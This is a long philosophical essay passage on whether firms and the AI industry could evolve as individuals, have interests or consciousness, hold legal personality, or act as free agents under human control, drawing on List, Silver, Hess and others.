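Schönfeldt develops this proposal in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, also from 2026. The paper is a short, preliminary theoretical analysis with no data on actual businesses. Schönfeldt argues that most firms don't replicate regularly because training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes a lot of resources. AI agents that had learned from working with human colleagues could be duplicated by copying their code, and the copies would carry much of that structure. The new organisation would hire and train people for the remaining jobs. Organisations that failed to acquire enough resources couldn't replicate, so those with more successful traits would leave more descendants.

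If people and AI agents did better inside these organisations than outside them, Schönfeldt thinks they could gradually become parts of a new individual without anyone intending it. Rainey's agreement adds little support, because Schönfeldt builds on Rainey's paper, in which Rainey thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about business structures.

The proposal addresses a real obstacle, since copying an agent is far quicker than passing on employees' unwritten skills. But faster copying could just as easily enlarge the existing firm as give it descendants. Suppose a developer copies its AI agents into ten new offices and sends them all the same updates every week. Head office can correct any office that departs from the standard, and it keeps the profits. The developer has grown in the same way as a restaurant chain that opens more branches.

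The offices would be offspring only if they kept some of their differences and could start further offices that inherited those differences. Owners have reason to prevent this, because an independent copy is a competitor. Copying would be more likely to create lineages if departing employees took the agents with them, or if the firm sold the whole package to anyone who wanted to start a similar business.

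### What spin-offs take with them

Firms already have something like offspring in spin-offs, which economists who study them define as companies whose founders previously worked for another firm in the same industry. In many innovative industries, spin-offs make up a fifth or more of new entrants, and they tend to do better than other start-ups.

The economist Steven Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital*, studied spin-offs in American car manufacturing, using data on the origin, location and years of production of every firm that entered the industry from 1895 to 1966. He attributed the industry's concentration around Detroit to four successful early entrants and their many successful spin-offs, rather than to the usual advantages of having similar firms nearby.

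Success that appears to run in families of firms could have causes other than inheritance. The second Klepper paper also finds that early entrants had strong advantages, and a firm that succeeds through good timing may have no trait to pass on. Good firms may also attract the kind of people who go on to start good firms. Klepper's explanation isn't settled. Pillai's *Scaling Production* calls it the most prominent account of Detroit's rise but re-examines it because of two anomalies.

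Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, looked more directly at what passes from parent to offspring. They modeled spin-offs as using knowledge from their parents, and tested the model on every firm that entered the laser industry from its beginning through 1994. The results supported the model's basic premise that spin-offs inherit knowledge that shapes their initial character. This is the best evidence for heredity between firms, because it concerns the new company's character as well as its success.

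In Klepper's theory, employees leave to found spin-offs because they disagree with their employer, and this disagreement also limits what the spin-offs inherit. If an engineer wants to build a cheap car and her managers refuse, she may take their production methods to a new firm but reject their strategy. The new firm then resembles its parent in know-how but differs on the issue that caused the split. To measure heredity, a researcher would have to check, for each trait, whether spin-offs resemble their own parents more than they resemble other firms of the same age.

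### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic is a spin-off in this sense. It was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, and Tom Brown, the first author of its 2020 paper on GPT-3. Several founders had worked on an OpenAI study which found that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, training data and computing. The founders took years of experience in training large models, which is the kind of inheritance that Klepper and Sleeper describe, but they didn't take OpenAI's weights or datacentres.

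The new company also differed from its parent. Its founders have said they wanted to develop AI safely in their own way, and they set it up as a public benefit corporation, whereas a non-profit board controlled OpenAI at the time. This fits Klepper's account of founders who keep the know-how and change the policy they disliked.

It is harder to show how much of Anthropic's present character comes from OpenAI. Both companies train large language models and sell access to them, but so does Google, which isn't descended from either. AI researchers also publish papers and change employers, so methods spread between unrelated firms as well as from parent to offspring. A useful test would compare Anthropic with a developer of the same age whose founders had never worked at OpenAI. If the two were equally similar to OpenAI, shared methods and markets would explain the similarity without descent.

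Other firms also descend from OpenAI. Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. There are enough of these firms to call them a family, but they are too few and too recent to show whether traits that came from OpenAI help a firm to leave successors of its own.

### How long companies last

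Selection can also work through survival, for which there is much better evidence. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. About half of any group of companies had disappeared after a decade, whatever their line of business, and the risk was roughly the same at every age. A half-life of ten years means that about 6.7 per cent of the remaining companies disappear each year.

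This is surprising if some companies are built to last much longer than others. Suppose half of them have a half-life of 5 years and half have a half-life of 20. After 20 years, one in sixteen of the fragile companies and half of the robust ones would remain, so robust companies would outnumber fragile ones by eight to one. The yearly death rate for the whole group would have fallen from about 8 per cent to 4.5 per cent. Daepp and colleagues found no such fall. Either listed companies don't differ much in lasting robustness, or they become frailer with age about as fast as the deaths of weaker companies make the group more robust.

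A listed company can disappear because another one buys it, and its staff and methods may carry on inside the buyer. The data also leave out firms that never sold shares to the public. *On the Mortality of Companies* follows start-ups from 1994 onwards, using datasets of more than 500,000 companies each. Survival fell more steeply in similar data from 1947 to 1954, so a firm's chances of survival depend partly on when it was founded.

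Lifespans also indicate how often firms would have to reproduce. If companies face a constant risk of dying and half are gone after ten years, the average company lasts about 14 years. A type of company would hold its numbers only if each one produced, on average, one lasting successor of the same type in that time. Employees do found new firms, but to show which types are spreading, the spin-off studies would have to record how many successors each parent leaves and which traits they keep.

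### A population of one

Natural selection requires a population of competing systems. There are many firms, but only one worldwide AI industry. The biologist Richard Dawkins raised a similar objection in 1982 to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that the Earth's living things, air and oceans together regulate conditions so that life can continue, as an organism regulates its own body. He argued that natural selection could have produced such a system only if there had been many rival Gaias, most of which had failed, whereas there was only one Earth.

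The same reasoning applies to the AI industry. If it turns out to be good at withstanding shortages, this can't be because it left more offspring than less resilient AI industries. A separate Chinese supply chain might mean there are two such systems, but two systems that never reproduce are still a poor basis for selection. Competition among firms doesn't solve this problem, because it can favour traits that damage the industry as a whole. Godfrey-Smith makes a related point about Gaia, that the parts of such a large system have no reason to cooperate and many opportunities to exploit one another.

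The biologist W. Ford Doolittle criticised the Gaia hypothesis on similar grounds in 1981, but in 2014 he proposed that a kind of natural selection can act on things that don't reproduce. Such things can still differ in how long they survive, and features that help them survive will become more common among those that remain. A biosphere could therefore have features that selection favoured, even though it has no offspring.

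Suppose there were 100 separate AI supply chains, 50 with a second supplier for every important part and 50 without. If chains with second suppliers had a half-life of 20 years and the others had a half-life of 5 years, 25 of the first group and about 3 of the second would remain after 20 years. The share with second suppliers would have risen from 50 to 89 per cent without any chain producing another, but the total would have fallen from 100 to 28. Godfrey-Smith points out that where nothing multiplies, fitness can differ only if the population keeps shrinking. If the chains reproduced, new ones resembling the survivors would replace those lost, and selection could go on improving them.

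With only one industry, survival can't favour one design over another in this way. Doolittle's proposal works best if we compare the AI industry with others, such as railways, which have lasted, and passenger airships, which haven't. We might then find that long-lived industries tend to have spare capacity and several suppliers. But the AI industry at its present scale is only a few years old, too young for us to learn much from its survival. Where its firms do have spare parts and second suppliers, a simpler explanation is that managers saw a shortage coming and paid for them.

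## Whether the complex can have interests of its own

Spare parts and second suppliers may help the AI industry survive, but that doesn't make survival good for the industry itself. People have their own reasons to want it to survive, such as wages, profits and working chatbots. To find out whether anything besides people has an interest in its survival, we need a case in which the industry ends and people lose nothing.

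Suppose a datacentre operator earns a steady profit, and its shareholders value the business at $300 million. A buyer offers $400 million for its land, grid connection and chips. The shareholders vote to sell everything and dissolve the company, and they spend part of the extra $100 million on compensating the people the closure affects. The technicians get equally good jobs nearby and a payment for the upheaval. Customers get help moving to another operator, and suppliers get the profit they would have made on future orders. Everyone agrees that they are at least as well off as before. When an official then removes the company's name from the register, is anything worse off?

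If closing leaves the company worse off, nobody can compensate it. Any money it received before closing would go to its shareholders, and afterwards there would be no company to pay.

### Goals, persistence and interests

The operator had a goal, because its directors had decided to double its capacity by 2030. It also tended to persist, because its staff replaced broken chips, trained new technicians and renewed its loans. Neither fact is enough to show that the operator had an interest in growing and surviving.

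Pursuing a goal isn't enough to give a system interests of its own. A company can pursue a goal that ends with its own closure, as when investors set one up to build one bridge or finance one film and wind it up once the work is done. Persistence isn't enough either. A whirlpool below a weir can keep its shape for years, but raising the river to preserve it wouldn't benefit the whirlpool. Pursuing a goal also isn't necessary, since a patient under anaesthetic pursues none but has a great deal at stake in the operation.

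The goal might not belong to the company. Michael Keeley held that people have goals for a corporation, but that the corporation has none of its own. If so, the decision to dissolve the operator disappointed at most the directors who had planned its growth. Silver (2018), in *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?*, gives a reply that anyone who regards companies as agents could use. An agent acts for reasons, and it has a reason to do something only if doing it might serve one of its ends. If the operator is an agent, then, it must have ends. But this doesn't settle whether the operator benefits when it reaches them.

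### Interests that need feeling

Many philosophers think that nothing can be good or bad for something that cannot feel. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, defines "narrow sentientism" as the view that a being has interests worthy of moral consideration if and only if it can have felt experiences that include pleasure and pain. On this view, the operator lost nothing when it was dissolved, unless companies can feel.

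Other theories hold that things besides pleasure and pain can make a life better or worse, but they still require feeling. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, consider the idea that friendships, knowledge and projects improve a life only if the person endorses having them, and that endorsing something means feeling positively about it. On this view, a new datacentre could benefit an engineer who is proud of it, but not the company that operates it. They accept that a company has "interests" in the way a plant has an interest in good lighting, but deny that such interests matter to moral claims.

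Silver thinks companies might have something like pleasure and pain. A company that fails to get a resource may lay off staff or rush into a badly planned project. If it wins an award for being a good place to work, it may hang the plaque in the lobby and buy champagne. These reactions function somewhat like pain and pleasure in a person, since they follow failure or success and affect what happens next.

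This argument is a challenge for philosophers who accept functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour. If they attribute desires to companies on functionalist grounds, they need a principled reason to deny that companies can feel pain. But Silver admits that it would be hard to show that a company's states play the whole role of pain, and his examples fall far short of showing it. In the champagne example, the employees enjoy the champagne, while the company only pays for it out of its budget.

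### Interests that need only desires

According to desire theories of welfare, someone's life goes better when they get what they want. Suppose a man wants his sister to recover from an illness, and she does, but he never finds out. On a simple desire theory he is better off, even though he feels no different. Veit's *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* quotes the philosopher Eden Lin, who asks why a being without feelings couldn't benefit in the same way. Lin thinks that if the man's welfare can rise without any change in his feelings, it is "implausible and ad hoc" to insist that only conscious beings can benefit.

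On one view, a man can have an interest in his sister's recovery, even if he never hears of it, because he cares about her. A company's plan, by contrast, can guide its staff without anything caring whether it succeeds. Vaidya (2025) would not see this lack of caring as an obstacle to moral standing. In *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, he rejects the claim that moral standing needs sentience and bases it on intelligence tied to preferences, which he thinks corporations have.

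Even if desires are enough for having interests, dissolution might not make the operator worse off. The closure ended its plan to grow, but the shareholders' vote was also part of how the company makes decisions. If the vote settled what the company wanted, the company changed its mind and then got what it wanted, like someone who gives up the piano and sells the instrument. A court order to break up the company against the wishes of its board and shareholders would more clearly frustrate its desires.

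Someone could object that the shareholders overruled the company from outside. The objection is more plausible if a new owner recently bought the shares to close the business than if its founders voted to retire. A desire theory therefore needs an account of whose decisions count as the company's. Silver points out that a company may act quickly to have itself bought and broken up if the price is right. He suggests that companies may not care about persisting, which may partly explain why dissolving one seems less regrettable than an animal's death.

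### Interests that come from functions

Drought seems bad for an oak, even though the oak has no feelings or desires. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor used cases like this to argue, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), that every living thing has a good of its own and deserves some respect because of it. Taylor was writing about living things, but Silver argues that companies also have a good of their own. It's good for a company to earn more than it spends, for example, and bad for it to take on too much debt.

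The obvious reply is that these things are good only for the people involved. Silver answers that something can be in a company's long-term interest even if nobody currently involved gains from it. All the shareholders might sell their shares before the benefit arrives, and by then the company might have entirely new employees and customers. But in that case the later shareholders and employees still benefit. In the case of the dissolved operator, nobody's gain or loss remains to explain why survival would have been better.

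A plant has no shareholders, so a different account must explain why drought is bad for it. According to selected-function (or "aetiological") accounts, a part's function depends on its history. Hearts make noise as well as pumping blood, but pumping is their function because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. An oak's roots have the function of taking up water for the same reason. Drought stops them from doing this, so it is bad for the oak whether or not anyone wants the oak to live.

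Firms may not have the kind of lineages that natural selection needs, but people also select things. Suppose the operator's managers tried several ways of preventing outages and kept only the one that worked, a row of idle machines. Those machines have the function of keeping the datacentre running. If selection by people counts, closing the operator stops its parts from performing their functions, and so makes it worse off in the same sense that drought makes an oak worse off.

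That conclusion has the awkward consequence that ordinary artefacts also have a good of their own. Basl and Sandler accept this in *The good of non-sentient entities*, which examines synthetic organisms, things that are both alive and artefacts. Engineers might, for example, build a bacterium from scratch to digest spilled oil. It would feed and grow like any other bacterium, so it would be odd to deny it a good of its own because it was designed. But if design doesn't disqualify the bacterium, it doesn't disqualify a can opener either, whose manufacturer chose the shape of its blade because that shape cuts tins. Rust would then be bad for the can opener itself, as well as for anyone who wants to use it.

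A review of John Basl's book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that all living things matter morally. If they reject the selected-function account, and Basl is right that no other account works, they lose their reason for thinking an oak has any welfare. If they accept it, they have to give moral status to many things that hardly anyone wants to include. The publisher's description mentions ecosystems, collectives and "everything from can openers to computers". Basl concludes that we should abandon the view that all living things matter morally.

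Basl can accept that the can opener has interests. In *Machines as moral patients we shouldn't care about (yet)* (Basl, 2014), he distinguishes psychological interests from the non-psychological kind that a plant might have. He argues that we should treat current machines as if they lacked psychological interests, and that any other interests they have needn't concern us. The same could be true of the operator. Closing it may be bad for it, but only in the way that throwing out a working can opener is bad for the can opener, and this gives the shareholders no reason to vote differently.

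### Interests that come from self-maintenance

Limiting interests to things that maintain themselves would exclude a can opener, which doesn't sharpen its own blade or replace its handle, but not an oak. The philosopher Sune Holm has defended an approach of this kind, in which a part's function is what it contributes to keeping the whole system going. History doesn't matter in this approach, so a newly engineered bacterium would have interests immediately.

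On this account, dissolution is about the worst thing that can happen to a self-maintaining company. Staying open would be good for the operator even if it lost money every year and its customers, staff and owners all wanted it to close. Someone who thinks companies exist to serve people will see this as a reason to reject the account. Its defenders could reply that they are describing what is good for the company, not what anyone should do about it.

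The account also covers things most people would want to exclude. A candle flame helps maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in fresh air, but blowing it out doesn't seem to wrong the flame. The stricter requirement of closure, that the parts of a system maintain one another, would probably exclude the flame. It might also exclude the operator, since outside suppliers make its chips and customers' payments keep it running. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, answers Holm by defending selected functions, so the choice between the two approaches is still disputed.

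If the largest set of parts that maintain one another includes much of society, any interest in continuing to exist belongs to that larger system. If the operator closed, its chips would be used elsewhere and its technicians would take their skills to new employers, so the closure would barely affect the larger system.

The complex as a supply chain or an industry doesn't fit these accounts any better than a firm does, except where self-maintenance is concerned:

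| Source of interests | One firm | One supply chain | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | No good evidence of any | No good evidence of any | No good evidence of any |
| Desires | Its board and officers can form them | Only those of its separate firms | Only those of its separate firms |
| Selected functions | Managers keep the procedures that work | Its parts have them, but nobody selected the whole | Its parts have them, but it has no rivals to outlast |
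| Self-maintenance | Repairs itself with bought-in parts | Makes more of its parts, but not its people | Makes still more, but not its people |

### Could a company be conscious?

If interests require feeling, a company can have them only if there could be something it is like to be a company. Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, consists of matter. A materialist has no obvious reason to think that consciousness requires a human body, so Schwitzgebel imagines aliens with very different bodies. One species has a brain spread across detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. Another looks like a woolly mammoth but has millions of insects in its head instead of neurons. Both hold conversations and plan for the future.

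Most materialists would call these aliens conscious, so they must accept that a conscious being can consist of scattered parts, and that the parts can be animals. The United States also consists of scattered living parts, which exchange huge amounts of information. It monitors itself, pursues goals and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel challenges materialists to find a difference that would make the aliens conscious and the country not. Silver notes that Schwitzgebel recognises that corporations might then be conscious too.

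The insects in the alien's head don't understand the conversation, so the understanding has to be somewhere else, presumably in the alien as a whole. But when a company answers a letter, an employee usually reads it and knows what the reply means. The conscious people in the company can explain its intelligent behaviour, so that behaviour is much weaker evidence of a further consciousness. This doesn't prove that the company feels nothing, and the company would be more like the alien if nobody in it understood its decisions. Someone who is sure that the United States isn't conscious could also use the argument against materialism.

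List accepts that companies are agents but doubts that they are conscious. He thinks consciousness occurs only in systems that, like a mammal's cortex, integrate information to a high degree and have massive, fast feedback between their parts. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, whereas two directors in conversation exchange perhaps 150 words a minute. Computers would speed up a company's communications, but List thinks conventional computers also lack the right kind of integration. He treats this as an empirical premise that later research could overturn. He also allows that a collective might conceivably be conscious if billions of people each imitated one neuron and communicated as neurons do, but no existing company is organised like that.

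His main source for the premise is the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how much information a system's parts generate together, beyond what they generate separately. This amount is called Φ (phi). A simplified version can be worked out for two offices that are each busy or quiet, with all four combinations equally likely. If each office always stays in its present state, the pair carries 2 bits of information from one day to the next. But each office carries 1 bit by itself, so the connection between them adds nothing, and Φ is zero. If each office instead copies what the other did the day before, the pair still carries 2 bits, but an office's own past doesn't help predict its future. All of the information then depends on the connection, so Φ is 2.

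The theory on which List relies also has an exclusion rule, so the example doesn't show that every group whose members influence one another is slightly conscious. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Suppose each of the operator's directors has a Φ of 100 and the company as a whole has a Φ of 3 (the numbers are invented). Then the directors are conscious and the company isn't conscious at all, whereas Silver says the theory implies that corporations would be conscious to some degree. The rule also means that a firm, its supply chain and its industry couldn't all be conscious at once, because each contains the one before.

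Under this rule, if closer communication gradually raised the company's Φ to 101, the company would become conscious and its directors would stop being conscious as separate people, although little about any one of them had changed. Critics see this strange consequence as a reason to doubt the rule. The rule therefore gives us a good reason to deny consciousness to companies only if we already accept the theory, which is controversial.

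In *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (2018), David Engel and Thomas Malone measured Φ in three kinds of groups. Teams of four people with higher Φ did better on a wide range of tasks, and groups of Wikipedia editors with higher Φ produced better articles. The Φ of the people and computers communicating over the internet rose over six years.

These results suggest that Φ captures something useful about how well people work together, but they don't show that any of the groups felt anything. The two offices that copy each other also have a positive Φ, and a team can score highly because its members listen to one another. Engel and Malone would have had to compare each group's Φ with that of its members' brains to apply the exclusion rule, and nobody can yet measure a brain's Φ in full. None of the groups was a firm or a supply chain. A similar study of the complex might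 help to predict which suppliers work well together, but it wouldn't show whether the complex would feel pain if one of them closed.

Silver argues that we shouldn't assume companies feel nothing, since we can't rule out corporate consciousness and might be wronging a whole class of beings. He quotes Schwitzgebel's remark that "large things are hard to see properly when you're in their midst". But we also don't know what a company would feel. For all we know, the operator might suffer from being kept open and find relief in closing. Caution is therefore a reason to keep investigating, but not a reason for the shareholders to vote either way.

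### What people owe to organisations

Even people who doubt that organisations feel anything may think that people can owe them something. Lovett and Riedener give the example of an academic who promises the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then goes on holiday. She seems to have wronged the university. Someone who grew up happily in an orphanage might owe it gratitude, and should perhaps give it money if it gets into trouble. But it would be absurd for the bank Goldman Sachs to claim a moral right to vote, or for the oil company Standard Oil to claim a right to life when a court considers breaking it up. Organisations seem to have some of the claims that people have but not others, which Lovett and Riedener call a "fragmented" moral status.

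We seem to owe these things to the organisations rather than to their members. The academic would still owe the programme to the university even if the staff who accepted the promise had left Oxford. The orphanage's employees may only have been doing their jobs, so perhaps none of them has a personal claim to gratitude. Buying each of them flowers wouldn't settle the debt, because the orphanage would still need money.

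The organisation's own features don't easily explain the pattern either. If an organisation had a claim to have promises kept because it is a rational agent, it would seem to have claims to vote and to go on existing too. If the claims depend on welfare instead, breaking up an organisation that has welfare would also wrong it, while breaking a promise to one that has none would not. Either way, organisations end up with all of the claims or none. Lovett and Riedener find it ad hoc to say that agency supports the claims to promises and gratitude while only welfare supports a right to life, since killing an agent interferes with its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

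Their own solution is that people have an interest in doing things well together, in a group that can do far more than any of them could alone. When the academic breaks her promise, she makes it harder for the university to act successfully, which sets back its members' interests. So we should keep our promises to organisations, but we owe this to their members. Goldman Sachs doesn't get a vote, because its executives' wish for one counts for less than everyone else's interest in keeping banks from distorting policy. Likewise, John D. Rockefeller had an interest in Standard Oil's success, but consumers had a weightier interest in fair oil prices.

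This explains what could be wrong with dissolving the datacentre operator, without giving the operator any interests. Lovett and Riedener think that taking part in a group is good only for people who do so willingly. A technician who works there only for the money might lose nothing if he finds another job at the same wage. An engineer who spent twenty years building up the place with her friends could lose something that redundancy pay doesn't cover. If the settlement has made her as well off as before, as the example assumes, no complaint remains.

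The explanation is weaker for organisations whose members don't care. If a supplier breaks a contract with the operator, the supplier still seems to have done something wrong, even if all the operator's employees are indifferent to its success. Lovett and Riedener allow for other duties to members, so they could point to the shareholders' loss of money, but then the wrong has little to do with the value of acting together.

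Silver thinks that philosophers who treat companies as agents should also accept that companies themselves deserve moral consideration. He argues that, on these philosophers' own assumptions, companies meet the conditions set by several theories of what makes something matter morally. On Immanuel Kant's theory, for example, a being matters because it can reason about what to do, and these philosophers say that companies can. Another theory requires the ability to care, and Silver argues that a company can care about its values without having emotions if those values guide whom it hires and where it invests.

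A defender of corporate agency can avoid this problem by rejecting these theories, as List does. He argues that non-derivative rights, which protect something because it matters in itself, require consciousness or at least the potential for it. This condition covers babies and many animals, whereas requiring membership of the human species would exclude animals for no good reason. Companies can still have derivative rights, which we grant because they serve some other purpose. A university, for example, needs to own buildings and employ staff to do work that benefits society. List thinks we should give companies and AI systems such rights only if this promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves.

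On that test, the operator's right to own its datacentre was justified as long as it served people, and the shareholders did not violate the operator's rights by giving it up. *The Ontological and Moral Status of Organizations* (2015) takes the stricter position that only individual humans have moral rights and duties, even if the best social science treats organisations as persons.

In practice, Silver and List are closer than they seem. Silver expects that companies would mainly need security for their property and freedom to earn returns for shareholders, which the law already largely protects. He doesn't claim that they have a right to stay in existence. The disagreement would matter most if a company could lose something that no person would also lose, and the compensated dissolution is the best candidate for such a case. Even there, Silver suggests that companies may not care about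 persisting, in which case the operator would have little to complain about.

### Legal personality without a life to lose

The operator was a legal person throughout, but that doesn't show that anything could be good or bad for it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes inherent reasons for legal personality, which appeal to moral worth, from instrumental reasons, which appeal to usefulness. Companies became legal persons largely because this let a business outlive its founders and limited its investors' risks. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand are also legal persons.

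Lawyers have disagreed about what a corporation is, and their theories describe its dissolution differently. If a corporation is shorthand for a web of agreements between people, those people have ended their agreements, and if it is a creation of the state, the state has withdrawn a status it granted. Only the "realist" theory, which holds that corporations develop interests and identities of their own, allows for a further loss. Chesterman observes that this theory appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges.

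It is more practical to treat legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that a state can put together for a particular purpose. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, uses a classification of rights by the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld, which shows what the operator's bundle contained:

- claims, such as a claim to payment from its customers;
- privileges, such as the freedom to use its own land;
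- powers, such as the power to sign contracts;
- immunities, such as protection against a landlord who wants to change the lease without its consent.

Each right comes with duties. If the operator can make a contract, it must also perform the contract. A legislature could grant some of these rights without the others. For example, it could let the firms in an AI supply chain set up a joint fund that can own money and pay claims, but can't employ anyone or make political donations. It could do this without deciding whether the chain was an agent or had interests.

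Laukyte argues that if AI systems meet the conditions on which we give rights to group agents, we should give them similar rights, suited to their abilities. Chesterman thinks the comparison with corporations fails, because corporations consist of people, whereas AI systems are made by people. He says most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but none has to, and for now none should. Neither Laukyte's argument nor Chesterman's implies that an AI company can be hurt.

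The law's treatment of dissolved companies also fits the idea of a bundle better than that of a life. In Britain, a court can order the registrar to restore a dissolved company to the register, for example so that someone it injured can bring a claim. The company then counts as having existed all along. Lawyers regard this as a convenient way to deal with unfinished business, not as bringing a dead company back to life.

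## What human control changes

People can dissolve a company, close a datacentre or unplug a rack of chips. Saying that people control the complex can mean several things, and most of them don't rule out its being an agent or an organism.

### Components, controllers and outside authorities

Suppose a datacentre operator has 200 technicians, a board of nine directors and a building permit from the local council. The technicians are components of the operator. If they all walk out, failed chips pile up and the operator eventually has to shut down, much as an animal dies when its heart fails. But their jobs don't let them choose where the operator builds next.

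The directors control the operator from within the complex. When they vote at a proper meeting to build a second datacentre, the operator has decided to build one. Human control in this sense means only that the operator's decisions consist of human activity. This does not count against the operator's agency, just as a person is still an agent even though neurons move her arm.

The council is an outside authority. It takes no part in the operator's decisions, but it can forbid some options and make others expensive. Laws do the same to people, and a driver who stops at a red light is still an agent. One person can have all three roles. An engineer might repair the operator's machines, sit on its safety committee and vote in the council election.

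Outside authorities can regulate a supply chain, but nobody's decision counts as the decision of the whole chain. The same is true of the AI industry. The claim that people control the industry can therefore mean that it needs people, that people run each firm in it, or that governments could restrict it. It can't mean that somebody directs the whole industry as a board directs a company.

### The puppet objection

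In *The free will of corporations* (2014), the philosopher Kendy Hess discusses the common objection that corporations can't be moral agents because they have no free will. On this view, they are puppets "dancing on strings controlled by external forces". For an AI developer, these forces might be investors who want growth, a cloud company that supplies its computing, and rivals who will take its customers if it slows down. The philosopher Ish Haji argues that groups face an "uphill battle" to count as the ultimate originators of what they do.

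Hess replies that a corporation acts from its own "actional springs", a phrase she takes from Haji, and that it has its own ways of responding to reasons. These springs can form without anyone planning them. Suppose a developer's sales team promises delivery dates, its safety team gets whatever weeks are left, and its bonuses reward finished features. The developer will regularly act as if speed matters more than testing, although nobody decided this and most of the staff might deny it. New employees will continue the pattern by doing their jobs.

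The developer responds to reasons if it would change its behaviour given good grounds. If it moves a release date because of a bad test result, investors' wishes are one of the things it weighs. Investors then influence the developer by giving it reasons, much as employers influence employees by offering wages, whereas a puppeteer moves a puppet without giving it any.

The reply works less well for a developer that has no choice. If it depends on one cloud company and must accept any price that company sets, its directors may discuss the price at length without affecting what it pays. The developer could still be an agent in its research and hiring, since outside control over one issue need not extend to others.

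### Could the company have done otherwise?

List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, thinks Hess's reply leaves something out. Many people believe an action is free only if the agent could have done something else, and Hess says little about this. List requires three things for free will:

- The agent acts on intentional states such as beliefs and goals.
- It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
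- Its intentions cause its actions in the right way.

List's account of group agency already covers the first condition. For the second, he relies on how social scientists explain what firms do. An economist who explains why an operator built in Ireland has to suppose that it could have built somewhere else. List argues that if we have good reason to accept the explanation, we have good reason to accept that the operator had a choice.

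List argues that a system can have several possible futures at one level of description even if it has only one at a more detailed level. A board could therefore have more than one possible decision even if, as a critic might say, the directors' brains, and so their votes, follow from earlier physical events. Suppose that on Monday two of three directors favour a project. If they are Ana and Ben, neither will change their mind and the board will approve it on Friday. If they are Ben and Carla, Carla will change her mind and the board will reject it. Someone who knows everything about the directors can work out the result, but a description of the board that gives only its two-to-one split allows either result.

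List argues that every science has its own notion of what is possible, which is his answer to the objection that the fork appears only because the description leaves out the names. A meteorologist, for example, can say that tomorrow might be wet or dry without taking a view on whether physics is deterministic. List also sees no reason to assume that directors are deterministic, since they seem to face choices of their own. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that a free choice requires a fork in the physical world. But if physics turned out to be deterministic, that person would have to deny free will to human beings as well as to companies.

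A company's actions can also be predictable and still be its own choices. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives the example of his own dislike of alcohol. His friends know what kind of drink he will order in a restaurant, but the order is still his choice. A company that always takes the more profitable contract may likewise be choosing each time.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt helps us think about outside authorities. A man called Jones has a brain implant that will make him perform a certain action if he doesn't choose to perform it himself. He chooses to, so the implant does nothing. Frankfurt thinks Jones acts freely and is responsible, even though he couldn't have avoided the action. List points out that Jones could still either act voluntarily or have the implant make him act.

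A regulator can play the same role as the implant. Suppose it will seal a datacentre's leaking cooling system unless the operator does so by Friday. If the operator repairs the leak on Wednesday because its engineers consider it dangerous, the repair is the operator's own action, even though the leak would have been sealed anyway. The repair would not be the operator's action if the regulator's contractors had to do it on Friday. So an authority that is ready to intervene can take away a company's agency only by actually intervening.

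### Whose intention makes the difference?

Even if a company has choices, the people in it might cause everything it does. Under List's test, an intention causes an action if the action wouldn't have happened without the intention, and would still have happened with the intention in slightly different circumstances.

Suppose the operator's nine directors vote seven to two for a second datacentre, and the operator then orders the chips. If the operator hadn't intended to build, it wouldn't have ordered them. If it had formed the same intention by a vote of six to three, it would still have ordered them. The operator's intention therefore passes both parts of the test. The vote of any one director in the majority fails the first part, because the motion would still have passed without it.

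Nine directors can vote in 512 ways, of which 256 produce a majority in favour. To predict whether the company will order the chips, it is enough to know that the vote was one of those 256. The company's intention can also depend on its history. If it has already bought the land and signed a contract for electricity, it may be committed to building even if few directors would now vote for it.

List adds that a single member is unlikely to be decisive, especially in a large group. This point is weaker for a small board. Of the 256 winning patterns, 126 are votes of five to four, in which all five supporters are decisive. In a group of 101 voters, only about 16 per cent of the winning patterns are that close. But List's argument doesn't depend on close votes being rare. It requires only that the company be one cause of what it does, and in a close vote both a director's decision and the company's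 intention can make a difference.

A company doesn't control everything that made it what it is. Its founders wrote its articles, and it started with their money in a market it didn't create. List calls control over one's whole history "ultimate control" and observes that people don't have it either, since nobody chooses their own childhood. Whether a company is a puppet therefore depends on whether somebody else is making its decisions now, and the fact that humans designed and own it can't settle that.

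### A company that repeats its owner

In some companies, the agent is the person in control rather than the company itself. Suppose one woman owns an AI start-up outright. She decides what it builds, whom it hires and what it charges, and her two fellow directors sign whatever she sends them. The start-up meets the impossibility theorem's consistency condition because its judgements are always hers.

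The start-up's intentions still pass List's test, since it wouldn't have signed a lease without intending to. But the owner's intentions pass the same test for everything the start-up does. Anyone who knows what she wants can predict what the start-up will do, and learns nothing more from its minutes. List holds that we should attribute choices to a system only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, which is why he doesn't credit a thermostat or a chess computer with free will. The start-up fails for the same reason, although the better explanation of its behaviour is another agent, the owner, rather than a mechanism.

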